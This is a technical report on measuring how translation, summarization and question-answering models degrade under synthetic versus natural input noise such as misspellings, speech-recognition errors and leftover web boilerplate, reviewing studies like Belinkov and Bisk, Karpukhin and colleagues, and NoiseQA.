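# Testing NLP models on synthetic noise when no labelled natural noise exists

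## Why test noise is manufactured and what must be chosen

Translation, question answering and summarization systems mostly learn from clean, edited text, and developers mostly test them on the same kind of text. In use, they receive misspelled questions, transcripts with wrong words, and documents containing stray text from web pages. A robustness test measures how much worse a system's output becomes on such input. Many of these tests use a program to add errors to clean test data. These errors are called synthetic noise, while natural noise is errors or stray text that arose through ordinary writing, speaking or processing.

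A summarizer for web news articles relies on another program, the extractor, to strip each page of its menus, advertisements and cookie banners, and extractors make mistakes. In *WCXB*, Foley (2026) marked the main text of 2,008 web pages, together with short snippets of boilerplate that a correct extraction should leave out. Six extractors let through between 2.4% and 22.8% of those snippets, and the strictest of them also lost about half of the passages it should have kept. So the summarizer will receive some stray text. To measure the harm, its developers would want a few thousand badly extracted pages, each with the stray text marked and a good summary attached.

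Foley's pages have the marks but no summaries. The large summarization datasets have summaries, but their noise is unmarked, and some of it is in the reference summaries, against which a test compares a system's output. Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Summarization*, found links, placeholder text and raw HTML in these summaries. Simple search patterns alone caught such flaws in about 4% of the test examples in CNN/DailyMail and 3% in Newsroom, two big collections of news articles. Researchers in this position usually take clean articles with good summaries and insert the stray text themselves. Krishna, Zhao and colleagues (2022) did this in *Improving the Robustness of Summarization Models by Detecting and Removing Input Noise*, giving the lack of labelled natural noise as their reason.

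### Two meanings of "labelled"

Noisy text can be labelled in two ways, and a dataset often has one kind of label without the other. The first is a correct output for each input, such as a reference summary, translation or answer. Most scores cannot be computed without it. The second is a set of marks showing which parts of the input are noise, or a clean version of the same input from which those parts can be identified. If a dataset has only correct outputs, testers can score a model on it but cannot tell how much the noise affected the score.

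Suppose a translator scores 85 on newspaper sentences and 78 on forum posts. The posts contain typos, but they also contain slang, jokes and unfamiliar topics, and all of this is in the seven points. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, ran into the problem with MTNT, a collection of Reddit posts with professional translations. Its makers estimated that only 2.18% of the English words in its English-French part are misspelled, so a poor score there may owe rather little to spelling. A clean and a noisy version of the same post share their topic, style and difficulty, and the difference between their scores is therefore the effect of the errors. (The estimate is usually steadier as well, because hard and easy items no longer add their own variation to the comparison.)

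Peters and Martins describe the ideal test item as a triple: the original noisy sentence, a hand-cleaned version and a good translation. They knew of no corpus of such triples. MTNT lacks the cleaned versions, and MultiLexNorm, a collection of social media posts with corrected versions, lacks the translations. However, *RoCS-MT* (Bawden and Sagot, 2023) had already come very close to the ideal. Bawden and Sagot normalised 1,922 English sentences from Reddit by hand and paid professionals to translate them into five languages.

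Their account also shows why such collections are rare. One of the two researchers rewrote every sentence and had to decide, case by case, what counts as an error. "Lol" stayed because hardly anyone writes it out in full. To make the test difficult, the researchers started their search from keywords such as "gr8" and "ttyl" and kept the passages with interesting deviations. The errors are real but far more frequent than in an average Reddit post, so a loss measured on these sentences is not the loss to expect in ordinary use.

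When a program adds the noise, both kinds of label take almost no extra work to produce. The program can record what it changed, and the correct output for the clean item can be reused for the noisy one. This reuse requires label preservation, meaning that the correct output for the clean input is still correct for the noisy input. Inserting a line of computer code between two sentences of a news article seldom changes the correct output, but a typo can. For example, hitting the 8 key instead of the 7 turns a question about 1987 into one about 1988, which makes the stored answer wrong.

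### Where noisy test input comes from

Programs are the cheapest of four sources of noise, and they differ a good deal in how closely they imitate people. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) bases its typos on each language's keyboard layout. Other programs paraphrase a sentence or insert irrelevant context, and *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) points out that such edits are meant to probe the model and do not reflect user behaviour. These edits may well expose a weakness, but they have no natural frequency, so nobody can say what an average loss over many of them would correspond to.

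Transplanted errors are real human errors that researchers collect elsewhere and insert into clean text. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, did this with lookup tables of human errors, and *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists* (2025) does it with misspellings from Wikipedia's edit histories. Belinkov and Bisk call the result natural noise, but this label obscures an important distinction, because people made the errors while the experimenter decided which words would contain them and how often.

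Elicited noise comes from asking people to retype clean test items or read them aloud. Both labels survive because the clean original is available, and human typing or a speech recogniser determines where the errors fall. But the errors differ from those people make when composing, because someone who copies a sentence can see the correct spelling, and someone who reads aloud does not hesitate and start again as a speaker would. Recordings passed through an older recogniser also cannot show the effect of newer voice interfaces, in which, as *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* notes, an AI transcription model rewrites what the user said.

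Finally, harvested input is text that already contained noise when it was collected, like the Reddit posts in MTNT and RoCS-MT. It is the only one of the four that contains natural noise in the strict sense, and the only one whose labels someone has to create afterwards.

### What a noise generator settles

A noise generator turns a clean input *x* into a noisy input *x′*. It is usually random, so the same sentence can produce many noisy versions, and it is natural to write the generator as a probability distribution, *q(x′|x)*. Whoever builds one chooses the type of noise, its rate, the unit used to measure that rate, and the position and field of the input where the noise is applied. Published papers describe some of these choices, while others appear only as defaults in the code.

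A noise rate is ambiguous without its unit. If every word has five letters and one of them is wrong, the noise rate is 20% of characters but 100% of words. When the noise is added text, the rate also depends on the denominator. If a document has as many stray words as original ones, the noise rate is 50% measured against the noisy text and 100% measured against the clean text. The actual rate may also differ from the requested one. For example, a program that swaps two inner letters of every word cannot change "the", which has only one inner letter.

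The position of noise matters for a summarizer because news articles put their main points early. When Kryściński and colleagues asked people to select the important sentences in 100 news articles, nearly 60% of the important information was in the first third. Leftover menus tend to come before the article and footers after it. A program that inserts stray text at random points spreads it throughout the article, so it tests the summarizer differently even when the type and rate of noise are the same.

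When an input has several fields, the tester must choose which of them to add noise to. A question answering system, for example, may receive a ten-word question and a passage of several hundred words. Errors in 10% of the passage mostly fall in sentences irrelevant to the answer, while a single error in the question may corrupt the only name in it.

### The robustness drop

Let *f* be the model, *y* the correct output and *s* a score on which higher is better. The robustness drop under generator *q* is

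$$D_q = \mathbb{E}\left[s(f(x),y) - s(f(x'),y)\right],$$

the average, over the test items and over the noisy versions that *q* produces, of the score on the clean input minus the score on the noisy one.

The score depends on the task. Translation is usually scored with BLEU or COMET. BLEU measures how many of the output's sequences of one to four words also occur in a reference translation, and it penalizes outputs that are too short. COMET is a neural network's estimate of the quality that human judges would assign, given the source sentence, the translation and usually a reference. Peters and Martins give COMET the clean source even when the system translated the noisy one. ROUGE measures the overlap between a summary and a reference summary, counting single words (ROUGE-1), pairs of words (ROUGE-2) or the longest sequence of words that occurs in both in the same order (ROUGE-L). F1 is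 the harmonic mean of precision, here the share of the output's words that are also in the reference, and recall, the share of the reference's words that are also in the output. Word error rate is the number of word substitutions, deletions and insertions divided by the number of words in the clean text, and robustness tests generally use it to describe how noisy a transcript is. Most of these scores run from 0 to 100, but drops in different scores can't be compared, because a point of BLEU and a point of COMET don't represent the same change in quality.

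*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions that together are sufficient for reading a test average as an expected value: the test data are independent of the model, the items are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. A synthetic test can meet all three for *q* and so estimate *D_q* well, but the noise in deployment follows some other distribution *p*, which nobody has written down. For the news summarizer, *p* depends on both the extractor and the pages. The leading extractors in Foley's comparison have F1 scores (on a scale from 0 to 1) between 0.87 and 0.93 on articles, but between 0.52 and 0.79 on forum pages. Testing on ten times as many articles gives a more precise estimate of *D_q* but does not bring *D_q* closer to *D_p*.

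If each input carries exactly one type of noise, the gap between the two has a simple form. Write *d_k* for the model's average loss on noise type *k* and *w_k* for the share of inputs with that type. Then

$$D = \sum_k w_k d_k,$$

and a change in the shares alone can reverse a comparison between models. The numbers in the following example are invented.

| | Loss on type 1 | Loss on type 2 | Drop, half of each type | Drop, 95% type 1 |
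|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 20 | 11 | 2.9 |
| Model B | 6 | 8 | 7 | 6.1 |

A test with equal shares of each noise type makes B look more robust. But A is more robust in any deployment where type 1 makes up more than three quarters of the noisy inputs, such as one where it makes up 95%. The test measures both models' losses on each type correctly, and its only error is that its mix of noise types differs from the deployment's.

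Real results show the same reversal. Krishna and colleagues tested several sizes of the summarization model PEGASUS on XSum, a set of news articles with one-sentence summaries. When the input contained as much noise as article text, the small model lost 10.2 ROUGE points to inserted code and 6.2 to inserted web addresses, while the middle-sized model lost 7.5 and 8.3. Across a mix of the two noise types, the middle-sized model has the smaller average drop only if code appears in more than about 44% of the noisy articles. But it scored higher than the small model under both kinds of noise, because it started from a higher clean score, so anyone choosing a model should compare the noisy scores as well as the drops.

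Work outside noise testing shows how much weights can matter. *BenchScope* (2026) reweighted six language model benchmarks at random and found a new overall leader in 38% of trials, or in 12% when the weights stayed close to equal. The leader changes easily when the top models have similar scores, and the order of two models with very different losses would be harder to reverse. The weighted sum is also a best case, because it assumes that *d_k* is the same in the test and in use. That assumption fails if the real noise is lighter or occurs elsewhere in the input. The sum also doesn't cover inputs with several types of noise at once, where the combined loss may not equal the sum of the separate losses.

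### Three strengths of transfer

A conclusion transfers if it is reached on synthetic noise and also holds on natural noise. How much transfer is needed depends on the conclusion. A developer deciding whether a summarizer is good enough to release needs the size of the performance drop to transfer. A developer choosing between two summarizers can use a test that doubles every loss, as long as it still ranks the models correctly. A developer who has already chosen a summarizer and is deciding between filtering stray text and further training on noisy articles needs the ranking of remedies to transfer. If the size of the drop transferred for every system, with and without each remedy, both rankings would transfer too, but the rankings can transfer even when the size of the drop does not.

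Model rankings seem to carry over from one test to another better than scores do. Freiesleben and Zezulka review the evidence from ImageNet, the best-known image classification test. When researchers rebuilt its test set using the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their order stayed intact. *SHELF* (2026) reports something similar for text: a synthetic library-cataloguing test ranked 24 models in much the same order as two collections of natural data did. But rankings don't always carry over. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), models typically moved six or seven places between a test of commonsense reasoning and the practical tasks it might stand in for.

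All of these rankings use scores, and a good model tends to score well everywhere. Ranking by robustness drop removes much of that common advantage, and there the evidence is weaker. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) compared image models by how far they exceeded the accuracy predicted from their clean score. Some synthetic changes to the images predicted this surplus on natural changes better than others, but none correlated highly with all the natural changes. More encouragingly, *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) found that carefully selected synthetic corruptions predict natural robustness much better than the customary ones. In both cases, the quality of the prediction depends heavily on the choice of generator.

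Rankings of remedies can also be misleading, because the designer of a remedy often knows which program generates the test noise. A model trained on swapped letters will do well on a test of swapped letters, whether it is robust in general or has only learned that program's errors. A remedy can also do harm that appears only when errors are few. Peters and Martins put a spelling corrector in front of an older English-French translation model and gained more than 40 COMET points when a program had corrupted at least half of the words. On the Reddit posts of MTNT, the same corrector lowered the model's score by about one point, while further training on similar posts raised it by nearly two.

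## Misspellings in machine translation: human errors and random edits

Developers sometimes add random misspellings to a translation model's training text to try to make it more robust. Two studies reached opposite conclusions about whether this helps with misspellings made by people. Belinkov and Bisk found almost no benefit. Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, recovered between 19% and 54% of the BLEU lost to human misspellings. Both teams translated TED talks from French, German and Czech into English, and both tested on human misspellings copied into the talks from other sources. Most of their models were trained on only one or two hundred thousand sentence pairs, and all of them date from before 2020, so the scores are out of date. But researchers still build tests from lists of human misspellings,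 and the disagreement can be traced to a few choices that every such test involves.

### Lookup tables of human errors

Belinkov and Bisk had no collection of misspelled sentences with translations, so for each language they built a lookup table of correctly spelled words, each with one or more misspellings that people had produced. The French table came from Wikipedia's edit histories, which record every correction, and covered 65,156 words. The German table combined Wikipedia edits with essays by language learners and covered only 1,344. The Czech table covered 6,036 words, all from essays by non-native speakers. The tables averaged between 2.5 and 2.7 misspellings per word.

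A program then replaced every word in the talks that had an entry with one of its listed misspellings, each equally likely to be chosen. This changed 41% of the words in the French test set, 40% in the German and 51% in the Czech. The German table is small but covers this much of the text because it contains many short, common words. It covers only 25% of German words longer than four letters.

For comparison, Belinkov and Bisk wrote four programs that produce synthetic noise:

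- Swap exchanges two neighbouring letters inside a word ("noise" becomes "nosie").
- Middle scramble shuffles all letters except the first and last ("nisoe").
- Full scramble shuffles all the letters ("iones").
- Keyboard typo replaces one letter with a neighbour on the keyboard ("noide").

Swap and middle scramble skip words of fewer than four letters. In the main experiments, each program changed every word it could.

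The researchers' own model, charCNN, represents each word with a convolutional network, a set of filters that slide along the letters and respond to particular short sequences. On clean French sentences it scored 42.54 BLEU. Swaps reduced this to 10.52, middle scrambles to 9.71, keyboard typos to 8.26 and full scrambles to 1.71. The model scored 17.42 on sentences with transplanted errors.

The keyboard program altered every word and the lookup table only 41% of them, so the two scores do not show that human misspellings are milder than keyboard typos. Gupta, Besacier and colleagues (2019) had a related problem when they reused the German table in *Character-based NMT with Transformer*. They measured how many BLEU points a model lost per percentage point of noise, and found a much smaller loss for human errors from the table than for random edits. They attributed this to the many words that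 have no entry in the table.

The units probably matter too. The random edits ran from 1% to 10% of characters, and the transplanted errors from 10% to 100% of words. Altering 10% of characters puts an error in about 41% of five-letter words, which is roughly the share of words that the German table can change at its 100% setting. If both kinds of noise did equal harm at their maximum settings, the loss per percentage point would therefore be ten times larger for the random edits.

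The ranking of models did not fully carry over from synthetic to transplanted errors either. Belinkov and Bisk also tested two ready-made systems, char2char, which reads individual letters, and Nematus, which reads subwords (frequent sequences of letters). In German, charCNN scored highest and Nematus lowest under swaps, keyboard typos and transplanted errors alike. In Czech, charCNN again led under swaps (6.56, against 3.90 for char2char and 2.94 for Nematus) and under keyboard typos. With transplanted errors, the Czech order reversed: Nematus scored 11.88, char2char 11.42 and charCNN 10.20. The gaps are small and the systems were trained on different data, so the reversal may not be stable. Still, choosing a Czech system by its score on swapped letters would have meant picking the one that did worst on human errors.

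### Training on one kind of noise and testing on another

To find out whether noisy training helps, Belinkov and Bisk replaced the training set with a noisy copy of itself and trained a new charCNN on it. They did this for each type of noise and for several mixtures, in which every sentence received one type chosen at random. These are some of the French results in BLEU:

| Training text | Clean test | Full scramble | Keyboard typo | Transplanted errors |
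|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 42.54 | 1.71 | 8.26 | 17.42 |
| Full scramble and keyboard typo | 39.23 | 39.13 | 38.22 | 18.71 |
| Transplanted errors | 28.77 | 1.03 | 6.61 | 36.00 |
| All three | 36.97 | 36.64 | 35.25 | 31.77 |

Training on scrambled letters and keyboard typos removed almost all the harm from both. Human misspellings inserted from a lookup table had lowered the score by 25 points, and this training recovered only 1.3 of them. The same training raised the score by 1.6 points in German and lowered it by 1.5 in Czech. Only models trained on the lookup table's misspellings could translate them reasonably well.

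A second remedy, Belinkov and Bisk's meanChar model, failed more strikingly. It represents a word by the average of its letters, which ignores their order, so scrambling a word cannot affect it. It scored 34.26 on French whether the words were intact or fully scrambled, while the ordinary charCNN scored 1.71 on full scrambles. On transplanted errors, however, meanChar scored 12.58, almost five points below the model it was meant to improve on. A test made only of scrambled words would make it look like an excellent solution.

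Spell checking had mixed success. Belinkov and Bisk ran the texts with transplanted errors through Google's spell checker, accepted its first suggestions, and translated the results with Google Translate. The French score, which had fallen from 43.3 to 16.7, rose to 21.4, and the German score rose from 18.6 to 25.0. In Czech, where the checker often offered a long list of possible word forms, the score fell by about one point.

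To see why synthetic training had done so little, Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 of the German errors by hand. They classed 34% as phonetic, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and 32% as omissions, such as "erfaren" for "erfahren". Swapped letters were among the remaining third. The sample is small, so each percentage is uncertain by about 15 points either way, but the results suggest that their programs had been imitating rather uncommon errors. They concluded that generating good synthetic errors would probably require knowledge of pronunciation and grammar.

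The error categories overlap, however. "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem" and "gekrigt" for "gekriegt" have a phonetic cause, but each is also the correct word with one letter missing. A program that deletes letters at random will therefore sometimes produce phonetic errors.

### How natural the transplanted errors are

The errors in the tables are human, but the program inserts them far more often than they occur in ordinary writing. Two words in five are wrong, compared with about one English word in fifty in the Reddit posts of MTNT. The program also misspells a word every time if the tables have an entry for it, even if only one writer in ten thousand gets it wrong. It chooses uniformly among a word's misspellings, so a rare error appears as often as the usual one.

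Inserting errors from a table of single words also loses the context in which they were made. Most of the French corrections concerned accents, verb endings and homophones, and a writer confuses two homophones in a particular sentence. One of the German errors is "zieht" for "sieht", which sound alike to many learners. Inserted into "Er sieht den Wagen" ("He sees the car"), it produces "Er zieht den Wagen", a correct sentence meaning "He pulls the car". A model that translates this faithfully loses points because the reference translation still has "sees". The substitution does not preserve the label, and this cannot be detected from a table of single words.

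The most serious problem is that Belinkov and Bisk used the same table of misspellings for the training and test sets, which affects the score of 36.00 for the model trained on transplanted errors. In German, for example, the table lists "Famielie" and "Fammilie" as misspellings of "Familie". The noisy training text contained these in place of the correct word, so the model could learn them as ordinary vocabulary. Its scores suggest that it did. In French it scored 36.00 on misspelled sentences but only 28.77 on correct ones, and in German it scored 34.59 and 25.79. A model that had learned to handle misspellings in general would be unlikely to translate misspelled sentences better than correct ones.

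Belinkov and Bisk checked whether the overlap made the test easier. The share of test words that the model had never seen in training was about the same with transplanted errors as in clean text, but it rose with every type of synthetic noise. This rules out one kind of unfair advantage over the clean test. It also means that the transplanted misspellings were mostly strings the model had seen in training, while the random edits kept producing new ones.

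Karpukhin and colleagues tested this directly by splitting the list of human misspellings in two, training on one part and testing on the other. The model behaved much like one trained without noise. They suggest that the listed misspellings were not varied enough to teach the model anything general. They published no figures for this experiment, so its precision is unknown, but the result fits the odd scores above. Much of the apparent benefit of training on human errors probably came from memorizing a particular list.

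In *Revisiting Robust Neural Machine Translation*, Passban, Saladi and Liu (2020) later used the same lists to further train an already trained German-English model, putting one misspelling in half of the sentences. Before this training, errors in 30% of the test words had reduced the model's score from 28.04 to 11.48. Afterwards it scored 27.51 on the same test. But the German list holds only some 3,400 misspellings, and the training data had 4.5 million sentence pairs, so each misspelling could appear in training several hundred times on average. The test included no misspellings held back from training, so it cannot distinguish robustness from memorisation.

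### Random deletions and insertions

Karpukhin and colleagues added only random edits to the training data, and no human errors. Each word had a 60% chance of staying unchanged and a 10% chance of each of four edits: deleting a letter ("whale" becomes "whle"), inserting one ("wxhale"), substituting one ("whalz") or swapping two neighbours ("wahle"). The program drew new errors on each pass through the training data. The test sets contained human errors transplanted from Wikipedia edits and corrected essays, again at the highest rate the tables allowed.

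The table below compares the two studies. All scores are BLEU on transplanted errors. "Random edits" means full scrambles and keyboard typos for Belinkov and Bisk, and the four edits above for Karpukhin and colleagues.

| | French | German | Czech |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Belinkov and Bisk:** words altered in test | 41% | 40% | 51% |
| Trained on clean text | 17.42 | 14.02 | 10.20 |
| Trained on random edits | 18.71 | 15.59 | 8.72 |
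| **Karpukhin and colleagues:** words altered in test | 53.74% | 39.36% | 24.53% |
| Trained on clean text | 11.48 | 12.49 | 16.64 |
| Trained on random edits | 19.43 | 23.34 | 18.91 |

The two studies took their errors from similar sources, but their French and Czech tests altered considerably different shares of the words. German is the fairest comparison because the error rates are nearly equal, and the models trained on clean text lost similar amounts, falling from 34.79 to 14.02 in the first study and from 34.20 to 12.49 in the second. Training on random edits recovered 1.57 points in the first study and 10.85 points, half the loss, in the second. The second study's model scored 0.67 points lower on clean German sentences after this training, and its score on misspelled text was still ten points below its score on clean text.

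Karpukhin and colleagues then repeated the German experiment with one type of edit at a time, and with each type left out of the mixture in turn. The score on transplanted errors was 12.49 without training noise and 23.34 with all four types of edit.

| Edit | Only this edit in training | All edits except this one |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 17.39 | 14.96 |
| Insertion | 15.00 | 18.81 |
| Substitution | 11.99 | 20.23 |
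| Swap | 14.04 | 23.07 |

Leaving out deletion lowers the score by 8.38 points, while leaving out swaps lowers it by 0.27. Training on insertion, substitution and swap together helps less than training on deletion alone. Substitution alone slightly lowers the score, yet removing it from the mixture lowers the score by 3.11 points, so a developer who tested each edit separately would have discarded a useful one. The single-edit models were also trained on less noise, since 90% of their training words were clean, which may partly explain their lower scores. The French and Czech experiments showed the same trend.

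### What explains the disagreement

Swaps, scrambles and keyboard typos all keep the number of letters in a word the same. Belinkov and Bisk never trained on deletions or insertions, which turned out to matter most. Karpukhin and colleagues got similar results to Belinkov and Bisk when they trained only on similar edits, with swaps gaining 1.55 points and substitutions losing 0.50. In Belinkov and Bisk's German experiments, training on swaps lost 0.65 points and training on keyboard typos lost 0.14. The choice of edits therefore very likely explains much of the disagreement.

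This may be only part of the explanation, because the studies differed in other ways. Belinkov and Bisk altered every word they could and fixed the noisy training set in advance, while Karpukhin and colleagues left most words intact and varied the errors. Leaving most words intact probably explains why their training did so little harm on clean sentences. Heigold, Neumann and van Genabith (2017), in *How Robust Are Character-Based Word Embeddings in Tagging and MT*, kept half of their training sentences clean, and noisy training did not affect their character-based model's score on clean sentences. It is less clear whether intact text also helps a model handle human misspellings.

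The architectures also differed. Belinkov and Bisk's charCNN processed the sentence with a recurrent network, which reads words in order. Karpukhin and colleagues combined the same kind of letter filters with a Transformer, which relates all the words in a sentence to each other at once. The German scores show that the Transformer was no more robust before training on noise. Passban and colleagues built a similar model, and its score fell from 27.08 to 11.59 when they misspelled 30% of the German words, about as large a drop as their ordinary subword Transformer's. But a Transformer might still learn more from noisy training than a recurrent network does. Training Belinkov and Bisk's model on deletions and insertions would settle this, but neither they nor Karpukhin and colleagues did so.

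It is also unclear why deletion helps so much. Frequency cannot be the whole reason, since 26.5% of the German test errors consist of one inserted letter and only 16.6% of one deleted letter. In the preprint of their paper, Karpukhin and colleagues conjecture that training on deletions and insertions might make the letter filters less sensitive to shifts in letter position. A substitution changes one position in the sequence that a filter detects, while a deletion shifts all the letters on one side of the gap, so several positions no longer match.

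If that is right, deletion should matter less in models without letter filters, and some evidence supports this. Gupta and colleagues trained Transformers that read letters or subwords directly, each on one type of random edit, and tested them on clean text and on every type of edit. Training on deletions gave a lower average score than training on insertions or replacements in both translation directions and with all three vocabularies. However, the tests included no human errors, so deletion might still be the best preparation for those, whatever the architecture.

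Karpukhin and colleagues counted how many of the altered test words a single edit of one of their four types could have produced. The share was 66% in German, 55% in Czech and 36% in French, while the training recovered 50%, 21% and 28% of the lost BLEU. Czech recovered less than French despite its higher share because 42% of its errors are substitutions. Czech learners typically confuse related sounds, writing "s" for "z" or "k" for "g", and a program that picks a random letter will seldom make the same mistake. Counting only deletions and insertions gives 43% in German, 23% in French and 13% in Czech, which matches the order of recovery. Three languages are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern agrees with the ablation.

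The way a lookup table of misspellings is compiled can make a remedy look more effective. For *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025) collected misspellings in six languages from Wikipedia's edit histories and kept only pairs of words that differ by one inserted, deleted or substituted character. By Karpukhin and colleagues' count, the same filter would have removed about 40% of the German errors in the older test, 46% of the Czech and 67% of the French. Random single-letter edits imitate exactly the kind of error that remains, so training on such edits would probably look more effective on the new table than on human errors as a whole.

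The filter does not restore context either. One of the German examples is "Ich will das Album hörten", roughly "I want to heard the album". "Hörten" is a correct past-tense form that would fit other sentences, but it is an unlikely slip in this one.

Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues chose a milder rate than the translation studies. They aimed to replace 20% of the words in a sentence, up to a maximum of four, but in practice altered between 9% and 15% of tokens. The effect depended heavily on the task. Nine multilingual models lost between 4.4 and 6.5 percentage points, averaged over languages, when judging whether one sentence follows from another, but less than one point when sorting short requests into seven types. The researchers point out that inputs in the first task are longer and so contain about three times as many misspellings. A similar noise rate can therefore mean one wrong word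 per input or four, and the loss on one task is a poor guide to the loss on another.

### The benefit at realistic error rates

The gain of 10.85 points in German was measured on text in which 39.36% of the words were misspelled. Karpukhin and colleagues call this setting a noise probability of 100% because the program tried to misspell every word, although it could not alter most of them. At a probability of 25%, it altered 9.72% of the words, and training on random edits gained 3.39 points.

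The preprint also has results for a probability of 6.25%, which the published version leaves out. The program altered 2.44% of the German words, and the gain was 0.22 points. In French it altered 3.32% and the gain was 1.15 points, while in Czech it altered 1.56% and the score fell by 0.12. These rates are much closer to ordinary writing than the maximum is. Training on random edits lowered the score on clean German text by 0.67 points, so interpolating linearly between the two German results puts the break-even point at about 1.8% of words. This is only a rough estimate, because differences this small could easily change if the models were retrained. Still, if the users of a German system misspell one word in a hundred, there is no clear reason to train it on random edits, even though this helped at the maximum rate.

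The result on Reddit posts is consistent with this. Karpukhin and colleagues trained models for English and French in the same way and tested them on MTNT without inserting any errors. The score rose from 23.6 to 24.1 from French to English and fell from 21.1 to 20.6 from English to French. They call this finding preliminary because they did not try many kinds of training noise. They also mention other researchers who improved scores on MTNT with a mixture of noise that included emoticons, profanity and extra function words as well as inserted and deleted letters.

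Their explanation starts with the low rate of misspellings in MTNT. Many of the unusual spellings are also far from the standard form. For example, "catho", a common abbreviation of "catholique", drops five letters. Training on single-letter edits does not prepare a model for such spellings.

The training may still help with real misspellings despite the null result. In the German test, errors in 2.44% of words lowered the score of the model trained on clean text by only 1.47 BLEU points. If misspellings in Reddit posts do similar damage, even a perfect remedy could add little more than a point, which would be hard to distinguish from no improvement in the Reddit test.

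## Questions that are typed, spoken or translated

People type questions to a question answering system, speak them to a speech recogniser, or write them in another language for a program to translate. Each interface introduces its own errors. In *NoiseQA*, Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues (2021) took 1,190 clean questions and made two noisy versions of them for each interface, one with programs alone and one with the help of people. The studies of misspellings in translation could compare their random edits only with human errors transplanted from other text. In NoiseQA, people typed and read aloud the test questions themselves, so the paired versions show directly whether noise made by programs does the same damage as noise made with people.

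The questions come from SQuAD, a dataset that pairs each question with a Wikipedia paragraph in which the answer appears verbatim. Ravichander and colleagues added noise only to the questions. A keyboard or microphone affects what the user enters, not the paragraph, which is edited text. A system that searches recorded lectures would need the opposite test, with clean questions and noisy passages.

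### Six noisy versions of the same questions

For keyboard noise, the program gave each word a 25% chance of having one random letter replaced with its left or right neighbour on an English keyboard. "What has a Lama determined to do?" became "Wjat has a Lsma determined yo do?" For the human version, three people retyped the questions. They could see the original, which kept them from misspelling unfamiliar names, but they could not see their own typing, so they could not correct it. About 52% of the retyped questions differ from the original by at least one character, and 26% by two or more.

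For speech, Google's text-to-speech program read the questions aloud and Google's speech recogniser transcribed the result. In the human version, three people read the questions and the same recogniser transcribed them.

The synthetic translation noise comes from back-translation, in which one program translates the English question into German and another translates it back. For the human version, professional translators translated the questions into ten languages, and Google's translation service turned them back into English. A machine makes the errors in both versions, but in the human version a person wrote the foreign-language question. Ravichander and colleagues acknowledge that even the professional translations are not what a German user would write, since the translators worked from English.

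They call the three versions made with people "natural". In this report's terms, the retyped and spoken questions contain elicited noise, and the translated questions also come closest to that category.

Ravichander and colleagues also built a keyboard test from Wikipedia's list of common misspellings, following the lookup-table method of Belinkov and Bisk. They kept 1,742 of its 4,518 entries, discarding those that seemed to come from not knowing the spelling rather than from mistyping. Although people made these errors, they class them as synthetic because a program inserts them into sentences where they did not originally occur.

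### Which interface does the most harm

The table gives F1 scores for two language models trained to answer SQuAD questions, BERT (2018) and RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained version of BERT. The translation rows use German. The last column is BERT's loss divided by the word error rate.

| Interface | Version | Word error rate (%) | BERT | RoBERTa | BERT's loss per point of word error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
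| None | Clean | 0 | 84.66 | 84.42 | |
| Keyboard | Neighbouring keys | 23.93 | 73.64 | 76.97 | 0.46 |
| Keyboard | Retyped by people | 7.42 | 81.84 | 83.37 | 0.38 |
| Speech | Synthetic voice | 16.61 | 77.02 | 81.38 | 0.46 |
| Speech | Human speakers | 30.67 | 67.13 | 73.61 | 0.57 |
| Translation | Back-translation | 29.36 | 79.08 | 80.93 | 0.19 |
| Translation | Professional translations | 43.34 | 79.98 | 82.13 | 0.11 |

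On the synthetic versions, keyboard noise lowered BERT's score the most, by 11.0 points, compared with 7.6 for speech noise. On the human versions, speech noise lowered it by 17.5 points and keyboard noise by only 2.8. A developer with only the synthetic results would have worked on typos before speech noise, the larger problem.

The last column suggests why. Random typos and the synthetic voice both lowered BERT's score by about 0.46 points for each point of word error, so their ranking in the synthetic test depended entirely on how much noise each contained. The decision to corrupt a quarter of the words set the amount of keyboard noise. The speech pipeline has no such setting, and its error rate depends on how well the recogniser transcribes the voice.

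Multiplying the word error rates of the human versions by 0.46 predicts a loss of 3.4 points for keyboards and 14.1 for speech. The measured losses were 2.8 and 17.5. This correction ranks the two interfaces correctly, and it removes more than nine tenths of the disagreement between the synthetic and human tests for keyboards and about two thirds for speech. Much of that disagreement therefore came from a difference in the amount of noise.

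This division is rough, partly because it assumes each additional error does the same damage. Jung and Choi (2026), in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*, mixed increasing background noise into synthetic Korean speech and passed the transcripts to large language models. One model lost 0.19 F1 points per point of character error when 3% of characters were wrong, 0.51 when 11% were wrong, and 0.60 when 50% were wrong. The four keyboard and speech figures for BERT also rise with the word error rate, from 0.38 at 7% to 0.57 at 31%. So the higher figure for human speech may be partly due to a higher error rate rather than a more damaging kind of error.

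Word error rate also counts every word equally. BERT lost 6.7 points when Ravichander and colleagues put a typo in every conjunction, pronoun and article, but 11.7 when they put one in every noun and adjective. Names matter particularly in systems that search a document collection before answering. Bao (2026), in *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness*, tested four such systems on synthetic speech in several accents. When the recogniser turned the film title "Hanuman Patal Vijay" into "Honourable Peter Vijay", no system could answer the question fully. On the dataset with the most names, when a system answered a question correctly from clean text but not from the transcript, the transcript had a corrupted name 87% to 96% of the time. With the same questions, voice and systems, a weaker recogniser raised the word error rate from 17.1% to 28.0%, but the largest loss among the four systems grew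 only from 19.5 to 21.4 F1 points. The loss per point of word error therefore fell by a third.

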